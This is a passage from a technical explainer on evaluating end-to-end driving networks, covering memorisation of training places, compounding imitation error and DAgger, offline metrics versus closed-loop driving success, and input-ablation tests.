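On nuScenes, the score fell by nearly two-thirds. Another network trained on the original split had drawn lane lines hidden behind trucks and a side road that no camera could see. It had apparently recognised the place, perhaps from its buildings or signs, and reproduced the map from training.

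Memorised places also help with driving decisions. NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes, and 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) divided the same recordings by place, which cut this overlap to 0.2%. They trained each planner once on each split and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three large planners with cameras scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the split by place. A planner that received only the car's own motion, and so could not recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

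Where the planners lost points is stronger evidence of memorisation than how many they lost. DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, had a gap of 6.9 points where a drive from the original training data had passed within 5 m in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Training on the exact test scenes gave it an advantage of about 7 points, hardly more than training on other drives through the same places. Its share of complete failures (scores of zero) rose from 5.4% to 10.6% on the new split.

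Both versions had to be tested on the same scenes. When Poh and colleagues instead tested each version on its own split's test set, one camera planner lost only 0.3 points and the planner without sensors gained 2.3, because the two sets contained different mixtures of cities and scenes. An engineer who compares a random-split score with a new-place score has the same problem, since the new place may have more or fewer bends. Calculating the error of always steering straight on each set gives a rough idea of how much harder one is than the other.

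Studies disagree somewhat about how general the effect is. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed a whole city from training and found no loss for one of the same planners, but their benchmark includes artificially rendered views away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues removed the same city and tested two other planners on recorded scenes only, and both lost about 11 points in that city.

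The evidence for steering itself is thinner. Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, used 11 videos from the company comma.ai and held out two whole videos, about an hour of driving. A network modelled on PilotNet had a root-mean-square error of 23.3° in steering-wheel angle. Eraqi and colleagues criticise an earlier paper, *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (2016), for testing on random chunks from every video, which they say makes the task much easier. That paper cites a mean squared error of about 4 for a steering network on the same recordings, which is a root-mean-square error of roughly 2°. The two errors differ more than tenfold, but the networks, frame rates and selections of data also differed, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the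 split.

*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022) added two human drives along the test road, one in each direction, to about 500 km of training data from other roads. In tests on a real car, a network that used laser scans then drove the road without interventions, while a camera network improved little, if at all. Two drives may have been too few for the camera network to memorise the road, or the light may have changed. A small gain from seeing a road beforehand therefore does not prove that a network copes well with new roads.

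### Changing the weather, the driver or the car

A test in new conditions is easiest to interpret if only one condition changes. If the training drives are all in sunshine and the test drive is in rain in another town, a high error could come from either the rain or the town. Two test drives, one on a familiar road in rain and one on a new road in sunshine, would separate these causes.

Driver and vehicle are harder to separate. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used real recordings from 150 drivers to train models to predict whether a driver was about to switch on driving assistance, which is a different task from steering. Guessing would score about 0.15, while models scored 0.45–0.47 on later routes by the same drivers. One of the simpler models scored 0.36 on new vehicle models and 0.24 on new drivers. But all except four drivers had used only one vehicle model, so a new driver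 nearly always meant a new car. The test routes also differed between splits. The results suggest that familiar drivers are much easier to predict, but they can't show exactly how much of that is due to the driver rather than the car.

A new driver in the test recordings might cut corners more or drive closer to the kerb. Some of the steering network's measured error would then reflect a difference in style, and its steering could still be safe. A new car tests the network more directly, because the camera may be at a different height and the car may respond differently to steering.

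### Copying the most similar frame

A nearest-neighbour predictor shows how well memory alone can predict steering. It stores every training frame with its steering angle. For each test frame, it finds the stored image that differs least and copies that image's angle. One way to measure the difference is to shrink both images and sum the squared differences between their pixels. The method requires no training and only a few lines of code.

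A more refined version, which *DiffClone* (2024) describes, first converts each image to a list of features. It then averages the actions of the k nearest training frames:

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d_i^2}\,a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-d_i^2}}$$

Here d_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour and a_i is its action. If two neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1 have steering angles of 4° and 8°, their weights are 0.78 and 0.37, and the prediction is 5.3°.

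The table gives mean absolute errors for an invented recording. On the random split, the training image nearest to a test image is usually an adjacent frame. By the earlier calculation for frames a twentieth of a second apart, copying that frame's steering angle leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 22% of what it would be if the car always steered straight.

| Predictor | Training frames | Random validation frames | New places |
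|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising network | 0.3° | 0.9° | 4.6° |
| Sound network | 1.5° | 1.5° | 1.8° |
| Copy the nearest training frame | 0° | 0.9° | 4.5° |
| Always straight | 4.0° | 4.0° | 4.0° |

An engineer who saw only the first two columns would choose the memorising network. In new places, that network does worse than always steering straight, and its errors on both kinds of test frame are close to those of the copying rule. The sound network's error also rises slightly in new places, which is normal.

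The copying rule is sometimes competitive. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) includes it among its baselines because it had performed well on complicated imitation tasks. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that some robot-arm networks essentially work this way, finding the closest training image and recalling its actions. When the experimenters showed such a network pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced a sequence of actions from its training data. The paper argues that such recall is useful for robot arms with few demonstrations. On a road, it would be useful only where the new view closely resembles a stored one.

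Beating the copying rule is weak evidence if the rule chooses poor matches. Raw pixel differences depend heavily on light and shadow, so the rule may match a sunny bend to a sunny straight road. Running the rule again using the network's own internal features to measure similarity gives a stronger comparison.

### Counting drives instead of frames

A learning curve shows how error changes as the training data grow. To plot error against the number of drives, an engineer trains the same network on, for example, 10, 20, 40 and 80 drives and tests every version on the same new places. Each version should get the same number of weight updates, so that the effect of longer training is not mistaken for the effect of more drives. Repeating the training at each size with different drives shows how much the error depends on which drives were chosen.

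A curve of score against the number of training frames can be badly misleading. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with about the same number of updates. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 in places it had not seen in training, because the extra frames had mostly helped it memorise the streets.

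Even separate drives add little if they all cover the same streets, as with the extra hours from one small town in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A second curve plotted against the number of places is therefore useful. Kieto proposes a related experiment for the CARLA network, with 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of recordings, but has not yet run it.

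### What a new place leaves unchanged

Splitting recorded drives by place cannot reveal that a network relies on a cue present in every place, such as grass beside every recorded highway or the green lane points in Kieto's images. In Poh and colleagues' experiment, a planner without sensors lost only 1.5 points when the training and test drives came from separate places, although it could not see the road.

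### Using the held-out drives only once

Even a well-chosen held-out set loses its value if engineers keep using it to choose between networks. Suppose 50 versions of a network all have a true error of 2.0°, and chance shifts each measured error by about 0.1°. If these shifts are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to have an error of about 1.78°, although it is no better than the others. With only a handful of held-out drives, the shifts would be larger, and the best score would fall further below the true error.

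It is safer to set aside several drives from separate places for testing before the first training run, and to make all choices by rotating the remaining places between training and validation. Drawing a new split for every experiment can leave no valid test data. An engineer in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* blamed constant re-splitting for this, because every drive had been in training at some point.

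The final score also needs a margin of error that reflects the number of drives. Poh and colleagues calculated theirs by drawing whole drives at random, with repeats, 2,000 times and recalculating the score each time. Drawing single frames instead would treat neighbouring frames as independent and make the margin far too narrow. If an engineer changes the network because of the final score, the drives used to calculate it become validation data, and the next final score needs new drives.

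## Why can a network with low held-out error still fail to drive?

Held-out drives, even those from new places, contain only views that a competent driver's actions produced. When the network drives, even a small steering error produces a view slightly different from any in the recordings. Researchers use the term covariate shift for the difference between the situations the driver reached and those the network reaches.

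Two networks with the same mean squared error can drive very differently. Suppose each sets the front wheels 0.5° off in every frame. If the first network's errors alternate between left and right, they cancel and the car wobbles slightly. If the second network always errs to the left, a typical car at 30 mph will be about 1.2 m off its line after two seconds, unless the network steers back.

### How can one mistake lead to hundreds?

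Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of imitation can grow with the square of the length of the drive. A simplified version of the argument treats every step as either right or wrong. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the car is on the driver's path, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it spoils that step and the T − t steps after it. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

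$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\varepsilon$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that, in general, if each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the network's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

Kieto's network acts 20 times a second, so a one-minute drive has 1,200 steps. With an ε of 0.001, the bound is 1,440 wrong steps, which is more than the drive contains. The bound is useful as a warning but can't predict how such a drive will go. The table compares it with two simple calculations of the number of wrong steps at the same mistake rate.

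| Drive | Steps | If mistakes have no after-effects | If the first mistake ruins the rest | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 1.2 | 502 | 1,440 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 72 | 71,001 | 5,184,000 |

If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, doubling the drive from 5 to 10 seconds nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. Kieto's network drove for hours on empty roads without a collision, so if it made mistakes at a similar rate, most of them did no lasting harm. Kieto also saw the car leave its lane, or even the road, and steer back. It is unclear where the network learned to do this, because its training data included only small deliberate offsets at the start of each recording.

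Severe compounding does happen in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a program that learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own previous prediction instead, so an error persists until another error reverses it. With 1,200 steps and an ε of 0.001, the formula they quote gives about 373 wrong predictions. A network that copies the driver's last action has much the same problem.

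### Letting the network drive while the expert supplies the answers

The damage depends on how easily a competent driver could recover from a mistake. Suppose the expert took over immediately after each mistake, and let u be the most that any single mistake could then add to the total cost. Let ε′ be the network's mistake rate on its own path, rather than the driver's. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most

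$$u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

In the proof, the network drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u, and only if the network makes a mistake at that step. After T such moves, the network drives the whole way.

If an expert could always bring the car back within two seconds, u would be about 40 steps at 20 Hz. With an ε′ of 0.001, the bound for a one-minute drive would fall from 1,440 to 48. Beside a cliff, u could be as large as the number of steps left in the drive, and the bound would be no better than before.

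Recorded drives give ε but not ε′, because measuring ε′ requires the network to drive. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a training method that makes ε′ small:

1. The expert drives, and a first network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new network on the whole collection.
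4. The second and third steps repeat, and the engineer keeps the network that does best in validation.

In some versions, the expert also drives part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first network doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger's theorem says that, under certain conditions, at least one of the networks has an extra cost of at most about uTε_N, where ε_N is the error of the best single network on the whole collection. A network too small to fit both ordinary driving and recoveries will have a high ε_N, so DAgger can't make up for a lack of capacity. The conditions exclude most neural networks, because they require a loss with a single lowest point. The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to uT, which would be impractical for long drives.

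In practice, a few rounds of DAgger can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested it in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The controller steered five times a second at a fixed speed, using a weighted sum of the colours in a 25 × 19 image. It had 1,425 weights, fewer than a third as many as the 1991 ALVINN. When it trained only on the human expert's laps, extra laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap (about 1,000 examples) per round, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

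A similar fault appeared in Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller had no examples of what to do when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck there. More recordings of the expert didn't help, but DAgger did, because the controller's own attempts produced those situations and the expert then labelled them.

DAgger works less well on busier roads. In the NoCrash comparison by Chuang and colleagues, more than half of its runs in dense traffic still failed. DAgger also needs an expert who can give the right steering angle for a car that the expert is not steering. An autopilot program can do that easily in a simulator, but a person in a real car may find it difficult.

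Some mistakes may be unavoidable, for example because the autopilot has an exact map and the network has only a blurred image. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that can't copy the expert everywhere has to interact with its surroundings to find out which mistakes are especially harmful. A recording alone doesn't show whether it is worse to steer 2° wide on an open bend or on a bridge.

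### What if no steering angle is ever exactly right?

The T²ε bound counts a step as right only if the network's action is identical to the expert's. That makes sense for a choice between braking and not braking, but a steering angle can take any value. A network that is 0.01° off in every frame has an ε of 1, and the bound for one minute becomes 1,440,000.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that more data doesn't solve this. As the number of examples grows, a learner's average error can shrink towards zero while its chance of matching the expert exactly on a new input remains zero. The paper also discusses a more optimistic result from 2024, which shows that a longer task need not make imitation harder if training penalises the learner for giving the expert's actions low probability. But that result, too, requires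 actions that the learner can match exactly, such as words or chess moves. Limiting the network to a fixed set of steering angles would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could themselves compound.

For continuous actions, errors can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. If a car's error grew by 5% per step at 20 Hz, an error of 1 cm would reach 1.3 m in five seconds.

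A network with low held-out error can still fail to drive, even when the expert's actions change smoothly with the situation and small disturbances die away if nobody acts on them, because the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds. Suppose two cars behave identically as long as the driver stays on the path, but off the path, the correction that steadies one makes the other swing further out. The recording contains no such corrections, so the network can't learn from it which car it is driving. Any smooth rule that matches the driver on the path will make at least one of the cars unstable.

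In an experiment on such a system, the validation loss of an ordinary cloned network fell as training went on, but the network strayed further when in control. In a simulator, this would look like over-training, but early stopping based on validation loss would not prevent it. Random actions worked better than any of the trained networks, because the system recovered from random errors by itself.

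Simchowitz and colleagues designed this system to be hard, and it doesn't show that cars behave this way. The theory is more useful for choosing a remedy. If disturbances grow on their own, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary driving can rule out exponential growth in error. But if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, and the expert reliably corrects deviations, the error bound for ordinary cloning grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

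*Action chunking* greatly reduced the error in the artificial system. With this method, the network outputs several future actions, and the machine carries them all out before the network chooses again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) warns that the improvement depends on a system that settles without correction. A car doesn't return to its lane by itself. At 30 mph, a car pointing 1° off course drifts sideways by about 23 cm every second.

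The same paper recommends noise injection for systems that don't settle. While the expert drives, a program adds small random errors to the expert's commands before the machine carries them out, so the recording includes the expert's corrections. ALVINN's shifted images served a similar purpose without moving the van. Including views from off the driver's path can also improve validation without a new training method.

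### Forty-five networks in two towns

Codevilla and colleagues measured how well scores on recorded data predict driving. They trained 45 networks in CARLA and tested each at 11 stages of training, from 2,000 to 500,000 batches. The networks differed in depth, loss, the amount and type of training data, and the measures against overfitting. They controlled only the steering, and the autopilot program that had produced the training data controlled the speed. Each test was 25 trips among traffic and pedestrians, either in the training town or in a new town with unfamiliar weather.

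The table shows the correlation between mean squared steering error and success in the new town, without the minus sign. The last column is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in success that a straight-line fit to the error would explain.

| Validation data | Correlation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera, ordinary driving | 0.39 | 15% |
| Front camera, noise added to the driver's steering | 0.54 | 29% |
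| Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 | 59% |

The side cameras pointed 30° to the left and right. Each showed roughly what the front camera would have seen if the car had turned that far off course, so these frames tested whether the network would steer back. An engineer can collect such data during an ordinary drive if the target steering for the side views includes the correction.

A correlation of 0.77 is high for this kind of comparison. Codevilla and colleagues also recorded how far the cars drove between infractions such as collisions, and that distance had the same 0.77 correlation with the success rate. Steering error on the side-camera data was therefore about as closely related to success as another measure of actual driving was.

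These figures cover only the half of the tests with the lowest steering error. Leaving out the worst networks usually lowers a correlation, because the remaining networks are more alike. The tests also include several versions of the same network, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

A network can make large steering errors and still have a low average error if those errors are brief. Two networks had similar prediction error, and plots of their steering against the autopilot's showed no obvious difference in quality. The first, trained on squared error with only the front camera, crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second, trained on absolute error with all three cameras, completed most trials. In one turn, the first network made a large but brief steering error that had little effect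 on the average over the whole recording.

The next table gives results for networks that differed in one respect at a time. The 25-hour network is the standard network.

| Network | Squared error, training town | Squared error, new town | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hours of data | 0.0086 | 0.0481 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 hour | 0.0025 | 0.0217 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
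| 5 hours | 0.0005 | 0.0093 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 25 hours | 0.0007 | 0.0166 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Shallow (4 convolutional layers) | 0.0005 | 0.0111 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Standard (8) | 0.0007 | 0.0166 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Deep (12) | 0.0011 | 0.0072 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Trained on squared error | 0.0010 | 0.0074 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Trained on absolute error | 0.0012 | 0.0061 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

A network trained on 12 minutes of data completed 44% of trips in the training town and none in the new one. Training on an hour of data cut the network's error in the training town by more than two-thirds but did not increase the number of trips it completed there.

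Among the three depths, the shallow network had the lowest error in the training town and the deep network the highest. An engineer choosing by that error would have picked the shallow network, which had the lowest success rate in that town and half the deep network's success rate in the new town. In the new town, however, networks with lower error had higher success rates, which supports validating in new places.

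The differences between depths may still be due to chance. With 25 trips per test, success rates of 0.12 and 0.04 mean three successful trips and one. Two equally good networks would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time. A gap as large as the one between the deep and standard networks, six successful trips against one, would arise by chance about one time in ten. Training the same design again with another random seed could change the results further, as it did in the twelve repeated runs on NoCrash. The table is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that deep networks drive better than shallow ones. The advantage of absolute error in the new town, 13 successful trips against 5, is harder to attribute to the choice of trips, but it still comes from only one network of each type.

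Surprisingly, adding side cameras and steering noise to the training data made little difference for Codevilla and colleagues. In the new town, the success rate was 0.04 with neither, 0.20 with noise alone, 0.08 with side cameras alone and 0.04 with both. Each figure again comes from a single network, and success was so rare that the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit. The study does show that off-path data can be useful for choosing between networks even where its value for training is unclear.

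### Which errors should count?

Without off-path data, an engineer can still choose a better measure than squared error. Let a_i be the driver's steering angle in frame i and â_i the network's. Codevilla and colleagues tested these three alternatives, among others:

$$\text{absolute error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\hat a_i-a_i|$$

$$\text{quantised error}=\text{share of frames with } Q(\hat a_i)\neq Q(a_i)$$

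$$\text{thresholded relative error}=\text{share of frames with } |\hat a_i-a_i|\ge\alpha\,|a_i|$$

The function Q classifies an angle as left, straight or right, where "straight" means any angle smaller than a chosen threshold σ. The thresholded relative error counts a frame as wrong if the error is at least a fraction α (usually 10%) of the driver's angle. The table applies all the measures to four invented frames, with σ = 2° and α = 0.1.

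| Driver | Network | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantised error | Thresholded relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 26° | 36 | 6° | 0 | 1 |
| 20° | 21° | 1 | 1° | 0 | 0 |
| 3° | 1° | 4 | 2° | 1 | 1 |
| 1° | 0° | 1 | 1° | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 10.5 | 2.5° | 25% | 75% |

The first frame contributes 86% of the total squared error, although the network is turning the right way. In the third frame, the network barely turns, but this contributes less than 10% of the total. The quantised error counts only the third frame. The thresholded relative error counts a 1° error on a nearly straight road, where it would slowly carry the car out of its lane, but not in a sharp bend.

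On ordinary front-camera recordings, squared error had a correlation of 0.39 with success in the new town, compared with 0.61 for absolute error, 0.64 for thresholded relative error and 0.65 for quantised error. Multiplying errors by the car's speed did not help. Summing signed errors over several frames to detect a steady pull to one side did not help either, which is surprising given the example of the two networks with 0.5° errors. One possible reason is that a network that pulls to one side on the driver's path may correct itself once the car begins to drift, which a recording cannot show.

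Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether the measures could be used to choose between networks. They made six comparisons in each town, such as one between networks of three depths, and checked whether the network with the lowest error was also the best driver. Squared error picked the best driver in 6 of the 12 comparisons and thresholded relative error in 10. Random choice would have been right in four or five, so squared error was not much better than guessing. Thresholded relative error did better only in the training town, where it was right six times and squared error twice. In the new town, each was right four times out of six.

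Under the thresholded relative error, nearly every prediction counts as wrong when the driver steers almost exactly straight, because the allowed error is then close to zero. Even the best networks in the study had an error of about 0.89. The measure therefore depends on small differences in the remaining tenth of the frames, and an engineer should check that these include some bends.

Codevilla and colleagues also scored three existing networks on real dashboard videos, without testing their driving. The networks chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. They were 90.0–90.4% accurate on straight driving but only 32.4–50.7% accurate on turns. The networks tested in simulation also crashed mostly on turns, so accuracy on turns is probably the more useful number.

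### Giving more weight to uncertain frames

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on harder routes, averaging 1.5 km. Its 82 networks were variants of the large planner TransFuser and controlled speed as well as steering. The study measured driving with CARLA's driving score, which is based on route completion and infractions.

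Here, thresholded relative error had a correlation of only 0.56 with driving, and quantised error only 0.22. Part of the drop for quantised error may come from its threshold, σ, which was 0.5. On CARLA's steering scale of −1 to 1, that would count all but the sharpest turns as straight. Kieto counted anything above 0.1 as a turn. An engineer should set σ from the steering angles in a recording rather than take it from another study.

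Aich and colleagues propose a measure that gives more weight to frames where the network is uncertain. They estimate the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues this random switching after training and runs the same image through the network several times. The variance of the outputs indicates how uncertain the network is.

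On an ordinary bend, five runs might give steering angles of 4.9°, 5.0°, 5.1°, 5.0° and 5.0°, with a variance of 0.004. At a fork, they might give −6°, 6°, 5°, −5° and 0°, with a variance of 24.4. The average at the fork is 0°, which would take the car straight between the two roads, and the problem shows up only in the variance.

The uncertainty-weighted error is

$$\text{UWE}=\sum_t\beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

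Here u_i is the variance for frame i (unrelated to the u in the earlier bound), and L_t is an ordinary measure of error. Aich and colleagues found that absolute and squared error were enough. The weights β_t set how much each measure counts, and γ controls the influence of the uncertainty. An error at the fork would count 6,100 times as much as an equal error on the bend with γ = 1, and 78 times as much with γ = 0.5.

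This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best older measure. When Aich and colleagues replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, the correlation rose to 0.80. Ensembles take a lot of compute for large planners, but training five copies of a network the size of PilotNet takes little.

The gain from 0.61 to 0.69 is less certain than it looks. Aich and colleagues say they optimised the weights β_t, but they don't describe using a separate set of networks to do it. If they used the same 82 networks to fit the weights and to judge the measure, some of the gain may come from the fitting. Only a few numbers needed fitting, so the effect would be small if the networks were independent, but many were different stages of the same training run or the same network with different amounts of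 dropout. Even with 82 independent networks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 would run from 0.56 to 0.79. A fairer test would fit the weights on some network designs and calculate the correlation on others.

Using dropout to create some of the 82 networks may have favoured a measure based on variation in their outputs, because switching off up to 30% of a network's units makes it drive worse and could also make its outputs more variable. However, Aich and colleagues also applied one network's uncertainty weights to all the others. The correlation was 0.67 with weights from a network trained for 10 passes through the data and 0.73 with weights from one trained for 40. This suggests that the measure works mainly by identifying difficult frames, and that one reasonably good network can identify them for the rest.

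The most relevant tests for small networks used real miniature vehicles whose only sensor was a camera, and the simplest network had five convolutional layers. On short indoor courses with constant lighting, where there were traffic lights and mechanical toys crossed the path, uncertainty-weighted absolute error predicted every measure of driving better than the alternatives. On a longer outdoor route over uneven ground, with five turns and three pedestrian crossings, it predicted success best, but plain absolute error predicted the driving score better. Plain absolute error is therefore a reasonable first choice for a small steering network, preferably calculated on views from off the driver's path.

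## What happens when the network is denied or given a false view of the road?

An engineer can find out which inputs determine a network's steering by changing one input, leaving the others alone and comparing the outputs. An average error does not show this, even if it gives extra weight to difficult frames. Pomerleau ran such a test on the first ALVINN in 1988. That network received 960 camera pixels and 256 readings from a laser range finder, which measures the distance to nearby objects. He left the camera on but replaced the range readings with a constant image of a scene without obstacles, and noticed no loss in driving performance.

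The network had learned to use the range finder sensibly. A hidden unit became less active when an obstacle appeared in the part of the scene where that unit responded to the road, and more active when an obstacle appeared to either side. But the weights were small, and the camera alone was enough for following a road. Pomerleau expected the range finder to matter much more off-road, where the van would have to avoid obstacles. The results of a test like this therefore apply only to conditions similar to those of the test.

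The false image was also realistic, because open ground can produce it. An impossible pattern might have disrupted the network and made the range finder look important.

### Seven ways to change the view

The same idea works for a camera image, but almost every way of altering one has side effects.

| Change | Sign that the output depends on what changed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey image | Steering changes | No road looks like this, so even a sound network may steer oddly |
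| Images swapped between frames | Error rises well above that of always steering straight | Neighbouring frames are too alike, and the new image may contradict the car's speed |
| Earlier images replaced by copies of the current one | The output switches from driving on to stopping | Other moving vehicles also appear to stand still |
| One region covered | Steering changes more than when an equal area elsewhere is covered | The edges of the patch can resemble a kerb or a vehicle |
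| Mirror image | Steering reverses | On a two-way road, the car appears to be in the wrong lane |
| Image shifted sideways | Steering changes by the amount needed to return to the lane | Distant objects move too far, and one edge of the image needs filling in |
| One cue edited, with the right action unchanged | Steering changes | The edit may also alter the road |

Swapping images has an advantage over a grey image, because an engineer can predict what it should do. Suppose a network steers by the image alone. After random swapping, its output f no longer has any relation to the driver's angle a. If the two have the same average, the mean squared error becomes

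$$E\bigl[(f-a)^2\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(f)+\operatorname{Var}(a)$$

For an accurate network, the predicted angles have nearly the same variance as the driver's, so swapping the images should raise the mean squared error to about twice that of the best constant answer. If the driver's angles have a variance of 25, the error rises to about 50. The swapped images should come from other drives, or at least from moments many seconds apart.

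With a grey image, the network outputs some constant c, and the error is 25 plus the squared distance of c from the average angle. The error is therefore 25 if c equals the average and 89 if c is 8° off. Because the increase in error depends largely on the arbitrary value of c, it can't measure how much the network relies on the image.

### When a grey rectangle gives the wrong answer

de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, ran several of these tests on large general-purpose models that accept images and text. The models had no special training in driving. From a view of a simulated highway from above, they had to choose an action such as stopping, slowing down or moving left.

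One model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, chose "stop" for every grey image, every image of random noise and every request without an image, but "slow" for 142 of 144 real frames. It only distinguished pictures of roads from everything else, and its actions had no detectable link to the obstacles ahead. Because the grey image changed its action every time, it would appear completely dependent on sight on that test alone.

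Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also stopped whenever it had no real image. But on real frames its actions followed the distance to the vehicle ahead, with a median of 5 m when it chose to stop and 27 m when it chose to slow down. The grey image left 40% of its actions unchanged because it already stopped in 57 of the 144 real frames. The model chose "left" in 50 frames but never chose "right" when those frames were mirrored. It apparently used "left" to mean that the road was clear.

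A third model, Kimi-K3, gave the same answer to an identical image only 21% of the time, so a changed answer after an edit was not evidence that the edit had an effect. A small steering network normally gives exactly the same output for the same image if dropout is off. Simulated drives can still vary, so an engineer should repeat some of them without edits to measure that variation.

Degraded images can do more harm than missing ones. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the images given to a driving model with 3 billion weights, without retraining it. The model also received the car's last three seconds of motion as text.

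| Camera image | Error on recorded drives | Safety score in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.311 m | 1.555 |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 |
| None | 0.333 m | 1.328 |
| Shrunk by 90%, then enlarged | 0.319 m | 1.066 |

On recorded drives, removing the image raised the error by only 7%. In closed-loop driving, removing it lowered the safety score by 15%, and heavy blurring lowered the score by 31%. Blurring must do part of its harm by adding misleading information, since removing the image did less harm. These scores are a rough measure of how well the model uses the image, because it crashed in 77% of scenarios even with the image intact. Rearranging large blocks of image features raised the safety score by 8%, perhaps by making the model more cautious.

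*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) describes a way to hide an object without adding a patch that the network could react to. The network receives a mask along with the image, and special convolutional layers leave the masked pixels out of their calculations. The network is also trained on masked images, so masks are not new to it during testing. But this makes it a different network from the one trained on ordinary images, and the two may rely on different cues.

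### Removing an input before or after training

Altering an input to a trained network shows whether that network uses it, while retraining without the input shows whether a network can drive well without it. A network may, for example, steer by the grass even though a version trained without any view of the grass would drive just as well.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested a planner by withholding information about traffic signs. The planner normally receives a list of objects that includes the signs. The experimenters hid the type of every sign but left the sign in the scene as an unnamed object, then ran the same trained planner through the same 580 episodes. The share of episodes in which it obeyed the signs fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, which is strong evidence that the planner used the signs.

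The exception was a crosswalk sign, which the planner obeyed every time with or without its label. Pedestrians and road markings gave the same information. So an unchanged output does not prove that a network does not use a cue, because it may use a second cue when the first is missing. Removing each cue alone and then both together would show whether it does.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports the results of retraining a large planner without some of its inputs, using three training runs for each version. Without the car's own speed and other motion data, the average score fell from 86.8 to 86.2 out of 100. Without the navigation command, it fell by 0.2, which could be due to chance. Retraining can't show whether the original planner depended heavily on these inputs.

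### How well can a planner score without a camera?

A blind baseline is a network that never receives an image, even in training. Zhai and colleagues built one called AD-MLP for nuScenes. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Two hidden layers of 512 units turn these into a path for the next three seconds. The network has about 283,000 weights, roughly as many as PilotNet.

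| Planner | Camera | Mean distance from driver's path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| AD-MLP, recent positions only | No | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| with acceleration | No | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| with acceleration and velocity | No | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| with all inputs | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

The full version came closer to the driver's path than either planner with cameras, but its command input partly reveals that path. By the usual convention, the command is "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds.

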